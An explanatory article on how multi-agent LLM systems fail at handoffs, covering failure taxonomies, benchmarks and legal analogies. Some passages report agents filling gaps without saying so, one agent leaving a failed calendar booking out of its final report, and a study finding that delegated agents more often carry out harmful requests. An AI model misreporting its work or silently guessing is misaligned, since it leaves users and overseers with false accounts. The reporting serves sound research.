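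| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| | Checking wrongly | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The group totals changed only slightly, from 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% in April to 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% in October. The types closest to handoffs changed much more. Failing to ask for clarification dropped by over 40%, while ignoring another agent's input rose elevenfold from almost nothing.

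The April version called the first group "specification issues", although repeated steps and missed stopping points make up well over half of it. The name could mislead readers into thinking that over 40% of failures came from unclear instructions. The researchers had renamed the group "system design issues" by the time they presented *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* at the NeurIPS conference, but *MASIF*, a 2026 paper on errors in agent traces, still lists "specification ambiguity" among MAST's themes.

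### Four modes that bear on handoffs

An agent disobeys the task specification when its work breaks a stated requirement. In the paper's example, a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game, in which players guess a daily five-letter word. ChatDev wrote a game with a small fixed list of words. The word "daily" doesn't say where the words should come from, so Cemri and colleagues asked again, this time for a game with no fixed word bank that picks a new word at random each day. ChatDev produced another fixed list, along with new bugs. This is good evidence that the wording wasn't the main problem, at least for this system and this task.

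The label "fail to ask for clarification" applies when an agent goes ahead on a wrong assumption even though something was unclear or missing. An example is the subagent that finds two Northgate folders in its search and opens the first.

Withholding information means that an agent has something another agent needs and doesn't pass it on. In the paper's example, from AppWorld, a supervisor told the agent in charge of a phone app to log in, and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username is the account's phone number, but tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected it. The phone agent then reported that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without telling the supervisor that the username had to be a phone number. The task failed after several more unsuccessful attempts.

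The supervisor and the app used "username" for different things, and only the phone agent could have noticed. When it asked the supervisor a question, it didn't mention that the username had to be a phone number. "The username must be a phone number. Which number is on the account?" would probably have solved the problem. Because the damaging omission was in the phone agent's report, a more careful handoff from the supervisor would have helped only if the supervisor had already known how the app worked.

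The last of the four, ignoring another agent's input, covers cases in which an agent received the information and disregarded it. In the Northgate example, this would be a subagent that read "Do not contact Northgate" and emailed the supplier anyway.

### Misreading, gap or disobedience

None of the 14 failure types is specific to misunderstanding. If a subagent misread "late" as "after the promised date", the study might classify the failure as disobeying the task, drifting off it or failing to ask for clarification. The study therefore can't show how often agents misread one another.

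MAST is better at identifying gaps in information. Withholding information creates a gap by definition. Failing to ask for clarification implies that a message or some other source was incomplete or ambiguous, although the label doesn't distinguish between the two. Ignoring another agent's input is the clearest case of disobedience, though Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different causes. An agent may lack a fact because nobody sent it, because the agent ignored the message, or because the fact got lost in a long context.

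Disobeying a specification could be any of the three faults. Cemri and colleagues list four possible causes: a poor prompt, a model that can't understand its instructions, a model that understands them but doesn't follow them, and badly designed roles. In the Northgate example, a judge model that reads the whole trace finds the manager's ban at the top and the email further down, so it may well mislabel a gap as disobedience.

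These definitions allow a rough lower and upper limit. Withholding and failing to ask are the two types that involve missing or unclear information by definition, and together they make up 7.7% of the recorded failures. The upper limit adds every type that an unclear message could plausibly have caused:

- disobeying the task or role specification (13.3%)
- not recognising when to stop (12.4%), since the instructions may never have included a stopping rule
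- drifting off the task (7.4%)
- ignoring input (1.9%), since the message may not have made clear that it was binding.

That gives 42.7%. With the April figures, the limits would be about 13% and 42%.

Both limits cover all communication, including the user's request and the subagents' reports. For the orchestrator's handoff messages alone, the lower limit is close to zero, because in every case the missing information may have been somewhere else, as it was in the phone example. The upper limit excludes verification failures, so it would be higher if some agents checked badly because nobody had told them what to check.

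The percentages also depend on which failure types the list includes, since a longer list would lower every share in the table even if the agents behaved the same way. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures from GitHub and from published research into 65 types, and 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The same paper credits MAST with finer distinctions in how agents coordinate. *MAADBench* (2026) adds two families of failure that MAST lacks: weaknesses of a single agent, such as faulty arithmetic, and errors inherited from an earlier step.

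### Redesigning the system

Cemri and colleagues also tried to prevent failures by changing the systems while keeping the same model and user requests. Describing the agents' roles more precisely raised ChatDev's success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check that compared the program with the purpose of the task raised it by 15.6 points. ChatDev's existing review agents mostly looked at whether the code would compile and whether comments were missing, and they had approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves.

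ChatDev still failed more than half of the tasks after the changes. AG2 had done well to begin with, and its gains were small. Neither change isolates the effect of clearer handoffs, since role descriptions are standing instructions and the check comes after the work. But the larger gain came from checking the result against the original aim, which a reviewer can do only if it has received that aim.

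Larger changes may achieve more. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work with MAST achieved improvements of up to 53% by adding an agent that keeps reminding the others of the state of the task, or by using fixed rules in the program to decide when a run ends. With either change, the agents have less to remember or work out from messages.

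### What 2026 models do

The models in the MAST study are now several generations old, so its figures describe the systems of 2024 and early 2025. Sebin and colleagues, who include some of the MAST researchers, applied MAST's list of failure types to 310 newer traces of an agent diagnosing faults in computer systems. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained 2.6 types of failure on average, compared with 5.3 for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. Failing to ask for clarification was a major cause of failure mainly for smaller models. These runs tested an agent using tools, so they provide little evidence about messages between agents.

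A list of failures needs a comparison with successful runs, because the same behavior can appear in both. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, the most common failure in MAST. An engineer who queries the same measurement several times may be checking that a repair has worked.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for debates, in which several agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Of 500 debates that ended in the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but successful debates recovered more often. A wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

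Nobody has compared the failed handoffs in the MAST collection with the successful ones. The October version compares failure types in successful and failed runs, but it doesn't count the handoffs that went well. Its data therefore can't show how often handoffs go wrong, or whether the messages that failed were vaguer than the rest.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) comes closer to separating gaps from disobedience. It applies MAST to failed runs of an agent that received advice from a stronger model. For each run, the researchers recorded whether relevant guidance was available and, separately, whether the agent's later actions reflected it. A run without relevant guidance had a gap, while better delivery would not have helped a run in which guidance was available but had no effect. On software repairs, ignored input accounted for a substantial share of failures when the agent did not choose when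 to consult the adviser, compared with under 2% in MAST's own figures. The difference may lie partly in the set-up, since an agent may be more likely to disregard advice than an assignment, and unrequested advice may come at a bad moment.

The most recent models still leave things out when they delegate tasks. For *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. The researchers identified 20 types of failure, including "scope distortion", in which an agent delegating a task drops, narrows or broadens a limit it was given, such as a price ceiling or a required approval.

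In one run, a coordinator handling a discount request asked a legal specialist whether an official review existed. The specialist replied with a record that approved the discount on conditions, including a 7% cap on renewal increases. The question was precise and the answer complete, but the coordinator never passed the answer on to the agent that kept the customer database, so the final entry lacked the conditions.

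Agents also failed to ask colleagues for documents they needed. One agent writing an antitrust memo listed an expert's report as "not provided", although a specialist in its directory had it. The agent had contacted none of its three colleagues. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1, so a developer who looked only at scores might have missed the problem. Whether an agent contacted its colleagues depended mostly on whether its assignment named the documents they held. This suggests that handoffs could easily be improved by having the orchestrator name a missing file and its holder when it knows where the file is, because a general list of available colleagues often isn't enough.

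Some agents handled bad requests well. A lead agent briefed a specialist on a legal memo that only the lead had and asked for an analysis. The specialist answered from the one document it did have and said it had no copy of the memo. Other agents filled in the missing material from the request without mentioning the gap. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often, so their work can't be used to update MAST's percentages.

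### Which agent caused the failure?

Other research tries to trace each failure to an agent and a step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error makes the run fail. Researchers score a method on whether it identifies the right step and, more leniently, on whether it identifies the right agent. If an orchestrator writes a bad handoff at step 3 and a method identifies the orchestrator's final report at step 20 as the error, it gets the agent right but the step wrong.

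Who&When, a set of failed runs with the decisive error marked, is a common test for methods that try to find that error. It has 184 runs, all from systems using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) identified the decisive step more accurately than methods that have a language model reason through the trace, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. That makes it practical to search many traces, but it doesn't settle which step should count as decisive.

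Definitions of the decisive step differ, and the choice of definition can shift the blame from one agent to the other. Suppose the Northgate subagent, knowing nothing of the ban, emails the supplier. If the decisive step is the earliest error that led to the failure, the orchestrator is responsible because it left out the ban. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Under that definition the subagent is responsible, because failure became inevitable only when it sent the email. Until then, it could still have searched the files and written to nobody.

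*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether a run would have succeeded if someone had corrected a given step and let the work continue from there. More than one step can pass this counterfactual test. In the Northgate case both do, because either restoring the ban or replacing the email with a file search would have prevented the harm. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, also allows for several interacting causes. Identifying several causes is more useful for improving handoffs than naming only one, because it shows that correcting the message was one way to prevent the failure.

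Developers can run such a test in practice. *MASIF* describes DoVer, a tool that edits a trace to test a hypothesis about the failure and checks whether the outcome changes. In the Northgate case, a developer could add "Do not contact Northgate" to the handoff and rerun the task several times. If the emails stop, the omission was a cause. If the subagent still writes to the supplier, it is ignoring a clear instruction, and the developer would do better to remove its email tool than to rewrite the message.

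## Two benchmarks that trace omitted information

To tell missing information from disobedience, a researcher has to know what each agent had and what it passed on. The MAST experts had to work this out from traces thousands of lines long. Two benchmarks from 2026 make this easier because their designers decided beforehand which agent would start with which facts. *AppSci-Bench* includes an audit that tracks exact names from an orchestrator to a subagent. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows office tasks through a simulated company of eleven agents.

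### The missing field name

*AppSci-Bench*, by researchers at the software company Uniphore, tests whether a language model can build an AI agent for a business. A simulated customer broadly describes one of seven jobs, such as checking contracts against company policy, and gives details only when the model asks. The model then writes and tests a program, which the benchmark runs on new cases. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 59.1% on a measure that counts only the worst of three attempts at each case.

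In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator interviews the customer and a coding subagent writes the program. The subagent sees only what the orchestrator types into two free-text boxes, one for the task and one for the context. Each call starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain. The orchestrator has instructions to include relevant context, but none to copy anything exactly.

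An orchestrator needs to copy some details exactly. The finished program receives each document in a field (a named slot in a structured message) called "file_data", and the orchestrator has this name in its standing instructions. In one attempt at the contract-checking job, an orchestrator running on Opus 4.8 mentioned that there might be files, and then told the subagent, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the field's name. Its code tried "content", "data" and "b64", in that order, but not "file_data", so the program never read the contracts it was supposed to check. It still scored 0.37 out of 1. In another attempt at the same job, the orchestrator told the subagent to "base64-decode its file data" (base64 is a way of writing a file as plain text), and that program scored 0.50.

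The subagent's three guesses were reasonable names for such a field. Knowing what is usual supplied most of the missing terms in the masked-contract experiment, but it helps little when somebody chose the name arbitrarily. A program that looks for a plausible but wrong name, such as "data", fails just as it would with an unrelated name.

The failure was silent because the code tried several names and carried on when none of them worked. A slide-making program built by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, required fields called "filename" and "content". When the benchmark sent "file_name" and "file_data" instead, the program returned an error for all ten test cases in each of three trials. It was just as useless, but a developer would have found the fault on the first run.

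### Where the name was lost

The Uniphore researchers audited 292 programs by seven models. For the three jobs with attachments, a script checked whether the code mentioned "file_data" anywhere. For the three jobs with a fixed reply format, a program failed if the benchmark rejected at least half of its replies for breaking that format. The script then classified each failure as a handoff loss if the orchestrator had the required name but never sent it, an elicitation gap if the orchestrator never obtained it, or an implementation error if the subagent received it and still got it wrong.

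The missing ban on contacting Northgate was a handoff loss. If the manager had never mentioned the ban, its absence would have been an elicitation gap, and the orchestrator could not have fixed it by writing a better handoff.

The audit found handoff losses in 29 of the 292 programs (9.9%), all involving the attachment field. These make up just over half of the failures that the audit could classify. The other 25 involved reply formats. In 19 of them, the orchestrator had not asked the customer during the interview which fields the reply should contain, so the information was missing before any handoff. In the remaining 6, the subagent had the information but made a mistake.

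The loss rate varied widely between jobs. Contract checking accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, slide-making for four and the analysis of customer calls for one, with 42 attempts at each job. The researchers point to a difference in the written specifications. The one for customer calls includes an instruction to decode "file_data" to read the transcript, while the one for contract checking has no section on the format of its input. On the contract job, the name "file_data" appeared only in the orchestrator's general instructions, away from the description of the work. An orchestrator seems more likely to pass on a detail that appears next to the task it is describing.

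The rate also varied by model. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 attempts each at jobs with attachments. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, Sonnet 4.6 in 6, Haiku 4.5 in 7 and GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest, in 8. The researchers conclude that strong models are largely immune to the interface failures they could measure. That is plausible, but 18 attempts without a loss are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. They also suggest, but did not test, that weaker models lose track of important details over a long task. No model lost the name every time, so the set-up does not make the loss inevitable.

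Programs with a handoff loss averaged 0.18 on contract checking, compared with 0.44 for the others. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between the models, because the models that lost the name most often also wrote worse programs in general.

### Why the true rate is higher

The 9.9% is a lower bound. If the orchestrator sent the name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit records an implementation error, even though the first handoff caused it. The audit also doesn't count harmless omissions. If the orchestrator left out the name but the subagent guessed it or found it in a file, the code mentioned "file_data" and there was no failure to classify.

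The choice of what to measure probably matters more. A script can check whether a field name appears in the code. The orchestrator also has to pass on company rules, the customer's answers and the conditions for testing, but nobody counted how often it dropped those. A search for missing names also wouldn't detect when an orchestrator adds details that nobody gave it, as *Lost in Delegation* reports for search queries.

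The researchers looked for signs of this wider loss by comparing their set-up with Claude Code, where one agent conducts the interview and writes the program. Opus 5 never lost the field name in their set-up, but its best overall score there was 55.7%, against 59.1% in Claude Code. The researchers attribute the rest of the gap partly to other context that the orchestrator failed to pass on. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the 59.1% came from runs in which the model also had instructions to test and improve its program repeatedly, and which used about twice as many tokens as the equivalent runs in the researchers' set-up. Without those instructions, Opus 5 used about the same number of tokens in both and scored higher with the subagent, at 55.7% against 51.7%.

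### The specification as a file

In Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model read the specification from a file called context.json. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never failed to read an attachment in this setup. The Uniphore researchers plan to give their coding subagent the same file and expect this to remove the part of the problem they could measure.

When an orchestrator writes a handoff, it has to notice that "file_data" matters, decide to include it and copy it without paraphrasing. Giving the subagent a file avoids these steps, because the subagent reads exactly what the customer's engineers wrote. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because Claude Code and Codex differ from the researchers' set-up in two ways. The coding agent has the file, and it also conducted the interview. A test that gave the subagent the file and changed nothing else would show the effect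 of the file alone.

Even with context.json, two attempts at another job, checking invoices, failed because the model never asked the customer which fields the reply should have, so the file couldn't supply that information.

### Incorporation by reference

Contracts use the same device, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A drafter can cite forty pages of standard terms instead of copying them out, and they become part of the contract. The US government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), has a ready-made clause for this. *52.252-2 Clauses Incorporated by Reference* (1998) gives the cited clauses the same force as if the contract set them out in full, and leaves a space for the web address where a reader can find them. The United Nations' commission on trade law added a rule for electronic messages to its model law in 1998 (UNCITRAL, 2026). Under the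 draft it considered, information does not lose its legal effect solely because a message refers to it without containing it.

Citing a document doesn't always incorporate it. In the Federal Circuit's *Beacon Point Associates LLC v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025), a company had offered to lease a surgical navigation system to a veterans' hospital in Atlanta for a year, with options for two more. Under its quote, the government had to exercise the options if it obtained enough money. The signed contract referred to the quote, but the line stating which items the government accepted ended in a blank. A standard clause in the contract also left renewal to the government's discretion. The hospital didn't renew, and the company claimed about $637,000.

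The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears disputes over US government contracts, applied a two-part test. The contract must identify the other document precisely, and it must clearly show that the reference is meant to make that document part of the contract. This contract identified the quote but did not make clear that the quote's terms were binding, so the company lost. An earlier quote from the same company had specified the sentence that the government's order should contain.

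No particular wording is needed to incorporate terms into a contract. In the Federal Circuit's *CSI Aviation, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security* (2022), a charter flight broker sought more than $40 million in cancellation charges. The contract expressly incorporated the broker's offer, which stated that the broker's terms and conditions "will apply to all operations". The court held that this language was enough to incorporate those terms, including the one on cancellation, and sent the case back.

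Both parts of the test are useful for handoffs. "The customer's files are in the project folder" doesn't identify a particular file. "See context.json for background" does, but a subagent could skim the file and move on. "Use the field names in context.json exactly as written" identifies the file and specifies what the subagent must do with it.

The handoff repairs by Sun and colleagues suggest that the second part matters more than one might expect. They restored a label marking the condition as blocking the action, the missing approval, the person who could grant it, and what to do in the meantime. With all four items, the receiving model recognised the condition as binding in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. Recognition fell to 40.6% without the label, but stayed above 90% when any one of the other items was left out. In a separate test, adding the label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2%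 to zero, while adding the missing approval alone cut them only to 73.4%. Like the court in the surgical case, the receiving model gave little weight to something the text mentioned but did not make binding.

The comparison is limited because a court will generally hold a business to incorporated terms it never read, but a subagent can't follow a file it doesn't open. For a detail as short and important as "file_data", the orchestrator should probably also put the name in the message. Two copies can conflict, though, so somebody has to decide which one prevails. Government contracts have an order of precedence for this, and in the charter case one official had ranked the broker's terms eighth.

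### Eleven agents with separate permissions

Agents can share information through a file only if both can open it. In EntCollabBench, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, agents often can't open one another's records, so they have to put the important information in their messages.

The simulated company has six departments and eleven agents, each with one role, such as human resources specialist, software developer or legal approver. The human resources agent can see the personnel system but the developer cannot, and the servers reject any call without the right identity token. Eight agents share email, a calendar, a chat service and file storage. The other three can only read policy documents and decide on requests. To involve another agent, an agent calls a tool that sends a message to that role. The recipient has a separate memory and works from the message.

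Each of the 300 tasks needs agents from at least two departments. The user's instruction describes the business goal, and the agents mostly have to work out who should do what. In a typical task, an agent updates a fault report, asks a colleague to revise a help article and has another send an email about it.

The benchmark saves the databases before and after each office task and compares the changes, along with the trace, against a reference solution, so a polite final message alone gets no credit. Three language models judge by majority vote whether each agent did its part. Their verdicts matched human verdicts in 97 of 100 cases. For approval requests, a fixed set of policy rules determines the right answer.

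The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53%. Individual agents did much better than the company as a whole. On single-instruction tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agents did their own parts correctly 88% of the time, but only 67% of those tasks succeeded.

Yu and colleagues infer from this gap that the main difficulty is in routing, passing on context and coordination, but the gap alone doesn't show this. A task succeeds only if every agent succeeds, so with three agents that each have an independent 88% chance of success, about 68% of tasks would succeed even if no agent wrote a bad message.

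The results for the agent that maintains help articles are more persuasive. Across all models, it did its part correctly in 64% of cases where the task began with it. When the task began with another agent and reached it through a handoff, its success rate was 34% to 55%, depending on where the task began. Tasks that start with the help-article agent may be easier in other ways, but the traces contain many cases where an earlier agent sent it incomplete instructions or nothing at all.

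### Three delegation failures

Yu and colleagues describe three ways in which delegation broke down, without saying how common each was.

Sometimes the agent doesn't delegate. For example, a human resources agent has to update a case and then ask the collaboration specialist to arrange a meeting, but it never contacts the specialist. Such a run has no handoff message, so research that starts from the wording of messages would miss the failure.

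In other runs, the agent delegates but leaves out essential information. In one run, the agent asked a subagent to change a help article without including the article's text. The subagent noticed and asked for the text. The first agent then ended its work without answering, so the task failed even though the subagent was right to ask.

An agent can also delegate too early. In one trace, an agent asked the testing agent to change a file on a new branch (a separate working copy of a program's files). The branch didn't exist yet, so the testing agent failed. The first agent then created the branch but never repeated its request. The task required both actions, and it would probably have succeeded if the agents had done them in the right order.

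Nothing in that trace suggests that the testing agent misread the request or lacked a detail. The same message would have worked ten minutes later, once the branch existed. A contract lawyer would make the branch's creation a condition precedent, an event that has to happen before a duty takes effect. An orchestrator could write "Once the branch exists, add the checklist to it", but creating the branch first is simpler.

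The benchmark's instructions may have made recovery harder. Agents are told not to ask the user for information, and not to ask a colleague again after an error if they can't add anything to resolve it. The first agent had something to add, since the branch now existed, but an agent that interpreted the rule cautiously might still give up.

A related fault is doing another agent's work before delegating it. In some runs, the developer agent wrote the testing checklist itself and then asked the testing agent to create it. The testing agent failed because the file already existed.

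Withholding the original request can also make a system less safe. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested were more likely to carry out harmful requests in full when one agent delegated the work to another. The second agent saw only the delegated instruction, not the original request or the first agent's reasoning, so it couldn't compare its task with what the user had asked for.

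### The arithmetic of chains

Forty of the office tasks come in stages, with a new instruction at each stage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78.33% of the stages, which Yu and colleagues call subtasks, and completed 50% of the tasks. The 40 tasks contain 120 subtasks, three in each. If every subtask had an independent 78.33% chance of success, the chance of passing all three would be

$$0.7833^3 = 0.481,$$

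or 48.1%. This is so close to 50% that the result looks like plain multiplication.

The match is a coincidence, because the benchmark doesn't score subtasks independently. Once a subtask fails, every later subtask in that task automatically counts as failed. The subtask rate therefore depends on the stage at which tasks fail as well as on how many fail. A task that fails at the first stage adds three failures to the total, while one that fails at the third adds only one.

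To allow for the rule, let $p$ be the chance of passing a subtask when all the earlier ones have passed, and suppose for the moment that it is the same at every stage. A share $p$ of tasks then pass the first subtask, $p^2$ pass the first two and $p^3$ pass all three, so the subtask rate is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3}{3}.$$

This equals 78.33% when $p$ is about 0.883, which makes $p^3$ 69%. By this better comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than would be expected from its subtask rate. The table gives both calculations for five models.

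| Model | Subtasks passed | Cube of that rate | Prediction with the scoring rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 48% | 69% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 33% | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 25% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57% | 18% | 41% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 7% | 24% | 5% |

The cube is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The prediction that accounts for the scoring rule is too high for all five models, which suggests that its remaining assumption, that every stage is equally hard, is flawed.

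The third stage is much harder. Averaged across the models, 77.3% of tasks passed the first subtask, 61.4% passed the first two and 24.5% passed all three. Of the tasks that reached each stage, roughly 77%, 79% and 40% passed it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's totals show the same pattern. It passed 94 of the 120 subtasks. Its 20 completed tasks account for 60 of those, so its 20 failed tasks account for the other 34. A failed task can have at most two passes, and only if it failed at the third stage, so at least 14 of the 20 failures happened there.

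Some of these late failures are handoff faults. In one task, for instance, Qwen3.5-122B sent the email and booked the meeting, then tried to update a help article itself instead of passing the job to the agent with the right tools. Others have little to do with delegation. In one GPT-5.4 run, the instruction asked for an event on "Alice's primary calendar". The agent used Alice's email address as the calendar's name, but the calendar's only name in the system was "alice-primary". The agent received an error, carried on with the rest of the work and did not mention the missing meeting in its final report. As with "file_data", a description had replaced an exact name, but this time in the user's instruction.

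Whole-task rates can't separate the losses caused by a handoff from the ordinary difficulty of the work. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) measure those losses by comparing runs in which an agent continues its own work with runs in which a fresh agent takes over from a summary, and they call the difference the handoff tax. Their model multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, which assumes that steps fail independently once context length and the amount of reasoning are accounted for. They state this assumption and acknowledge that steps in real runs also affect one another in other ways.

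Their invented example is an agent that reconciles a ledger. Its error rate rises from about 1% with a fresh context to about 5% by the twenty-second transaction, because earlier material accumulates in the context. Each handoff reduces the chance of success by about 2%. One agent has a 57% chance of completing 20 transactions without an error. Four agents that take five transactions each need three handoffs and have a 71% chance. If each handoff reduced the chance by 10% instead, the four agents would have about a 55% chance, slightly worse than the single agent.

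Anchan and Sen then tried a real version of the ledger task with one model. They used their measurements of context length and handoff loss to predict that splitting the work into groups of five would work best for ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. It did, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. In EntCollabBench, no agent has the permissions to finish a task alone, so using a single agent isn't an option.

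## A search experiment in which the question changed on the way

An orchestrator can also spoil a task by adding a detail that nobody gave it. In one experiment, a user asked for the release years of several titles, including "The Night We Met", a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, running on GPT-5, asked a subagent when Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met" came out. The subagent correctly answered 2015, but its instructions, though clear, described the wrong work.

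*Lost in Delegation*, by Stojanovska and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, compared agents that search the web themselves with agents that delegate the searching. On facts newer than the models' training data, the agents that delegated were about ten percentage points less accurate.

### Four ways to look up a fact

The questions were simple and independent of one another, so they should have been easy to delegate. Each request was for one kind of fact about up to five items: the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, the economic growth rates of countries in a given year, or the launch years of products that had won a design award.

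The experiment had four set-ups. With no tools, the model answered from memory. As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without a search tool had instructions to send every item to a subagent that could search. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer an item itself if it knew the answer. The orchestrator received only each subagent's final answer, not its searches. The orchestrator and subagents ran on the same model, so a weaker subagent can't explain the results.

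For each kind of fact, some questions were about years before the models' training data ended, mostly 2014 to 2019, and others were about 2025 or 2026. The table shows the average share of items the four models got right.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |

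The single agent did almost as well on newer facts as on older ones, so the answers were usually available. Forced delegation didn't lower scores on older facts but lowered them by nine points on newer ones. Letting the orchestrator choose whether to delegate didn't help. It answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, GPT-OSS-120B answered from memory that *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out in 2021, but gave the right year, 2018, when it had to delegate the question.

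GPT-5's scores fell the most. On economic growth in 2025, it scored 89% as a single agent, 43% under optional delegation and 35% under forced delegation. On new books, it scored 91% as a single agent, 52% under optional delegation and 60% under forced delegation.

Delegation did help in some of the 32 conditions, each a combination of a model, a kind of fact and a period. Forced delegation beat the single agent in 10 of them, and optional delegation beat it in 7. Qwen3-30B, a small model that did poorly on most of the questions as a single agent, improved in six of its eight conditions under forced delegation, by as much as 25 points on new products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 73% to 89% on older products. A model that handles a long list badly may benefit from taking one item at a time. Some of the gains could be due to chance, though. Claude's rise from 68% to 73% on recent growth figures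 is within the margin of error, and the newer Nobel questions covered only 24 people.

The search limits may account for part of the losses. A single agent with five books could make ten searches and use as many as it liked on each, such as four on an obscure title. A subagent could make only two. The orchestrator could send a second subagent after the same title, so delegation allowed more searches in total, but the second subagent started with no record of what the first had tried.

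All four models are older than the current frontier. Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available by September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The experiment's results appeared two months later. Newer models may make fewer bad guesses, but they will still encounter names newer than their training data.

### The song and the film

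The requests about books consisted of the instruction "Determine the release year for each of the following" and five titles, without the word "book". People more often speak of the release of a song or film than of a book, so the request was already underspecified when the orchestrator received it. The orchestrator guessed what kind of work the titles referred to and stated its guess as part of the task.

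Stating a wrong guess can be worse than leaving a gap. A subagent asked only about "The Night We Met" might have found both the song and the novel, and reported both years. Once the message named the song and the band, the subagent had no reason to look further. Similarly, a subagent given only the name "Northgate" may find two folders and realise the name is ambiguous. If the orchestrator guesses and writes "Northgate Haulage", the subagent will confidently open the haulier's folder.

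Splitting the list also removed evidence, because each subagent had only one title and a fresh context. All five titles in each request were books from the same year, so a single agent that looked up one title and found a novel would have a clue to the other four.

The other example shows that a false detail can persist even when a search turns up the correct information. Spiegel & Grau published Kathryn Stockett's second novel, *The Calamity Club*, on 5 May 2026. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the year of the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. Evidence of the 2026 novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave the user that year as the answer.

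Stojanovska and colleagues had another language model compare each request about a book with the orchestrator's first message to a subagent, or with a single agent's first search query, and list any details the agent had added. Orchestrators added more than single agents did. GPT-5 added the most, and under forced delegation it specified the medium (book, film, song and so on) for 98% of older books. The next table shows how often the medium was right when a model added one.

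| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, newer books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, newer books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | no figure | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the additions, not of all messages, so a 0% may be based on only a few cases. Optional delegation gave similar results except with Qwen3-30B, which got 53% of newer books right.

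Orchestrators also added authors' names, which were mostly correct for older books but always wrong for newer ones. GPT-5 named authors much less often for newer books, which suggests that it could detect to some extent that they were unfamiliar, but it still specified the medium. The models in the masked-contract experiment made a related mistake when they replaced unusual terms with familiar ones.

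Single agents also guessed wrong, but their guesses did less damage. A single agent has both the user's request and its own search queries in context, so when the results don't fit, it can tell which words came from the user and which it added. In a handoff message, the user's words and the orchestrator's guesses look the same.

### A false description does no harm

Courts often deal with partly wrong descriptions, especially in wills, and have an old maxim for them, *falsa demonstratio non nocet* (a false description does no harm). If someone leaves a friend "my black horse" but owns only a white one, the friend gets the white horse, because "my horse" still identifies the animal.

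North Carolina's highest court set out limits to the maxim in *Ehringhaus v. Cartwright*, an 1847 decision in the case.law database. A will left land to a daughter called Patsy and described her as born before her parents married, though she was born some years afterwards. The court held that a judge must respect every part of a description, especially when someone fits all of it. If nobody does, a mistake in one part doesn't defeat the gift as long as the rest identifies one person for certain. Patsy's name, her parents and her marriage to Charles Brite identified her with that certainty. The court also cited Francis Bacon's rule that a true name cures an error in the description.

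The subagent looking for *The Calamity Club* could have reasoned in this way. It had a correct title and a false description, "film or short film". It resorted to a guess, which suggests that it had found no good evidence of such a film. Without the false description, the message is a request for the release year of *The Calamity Club*, and the search results had identified a novel of that name three times.

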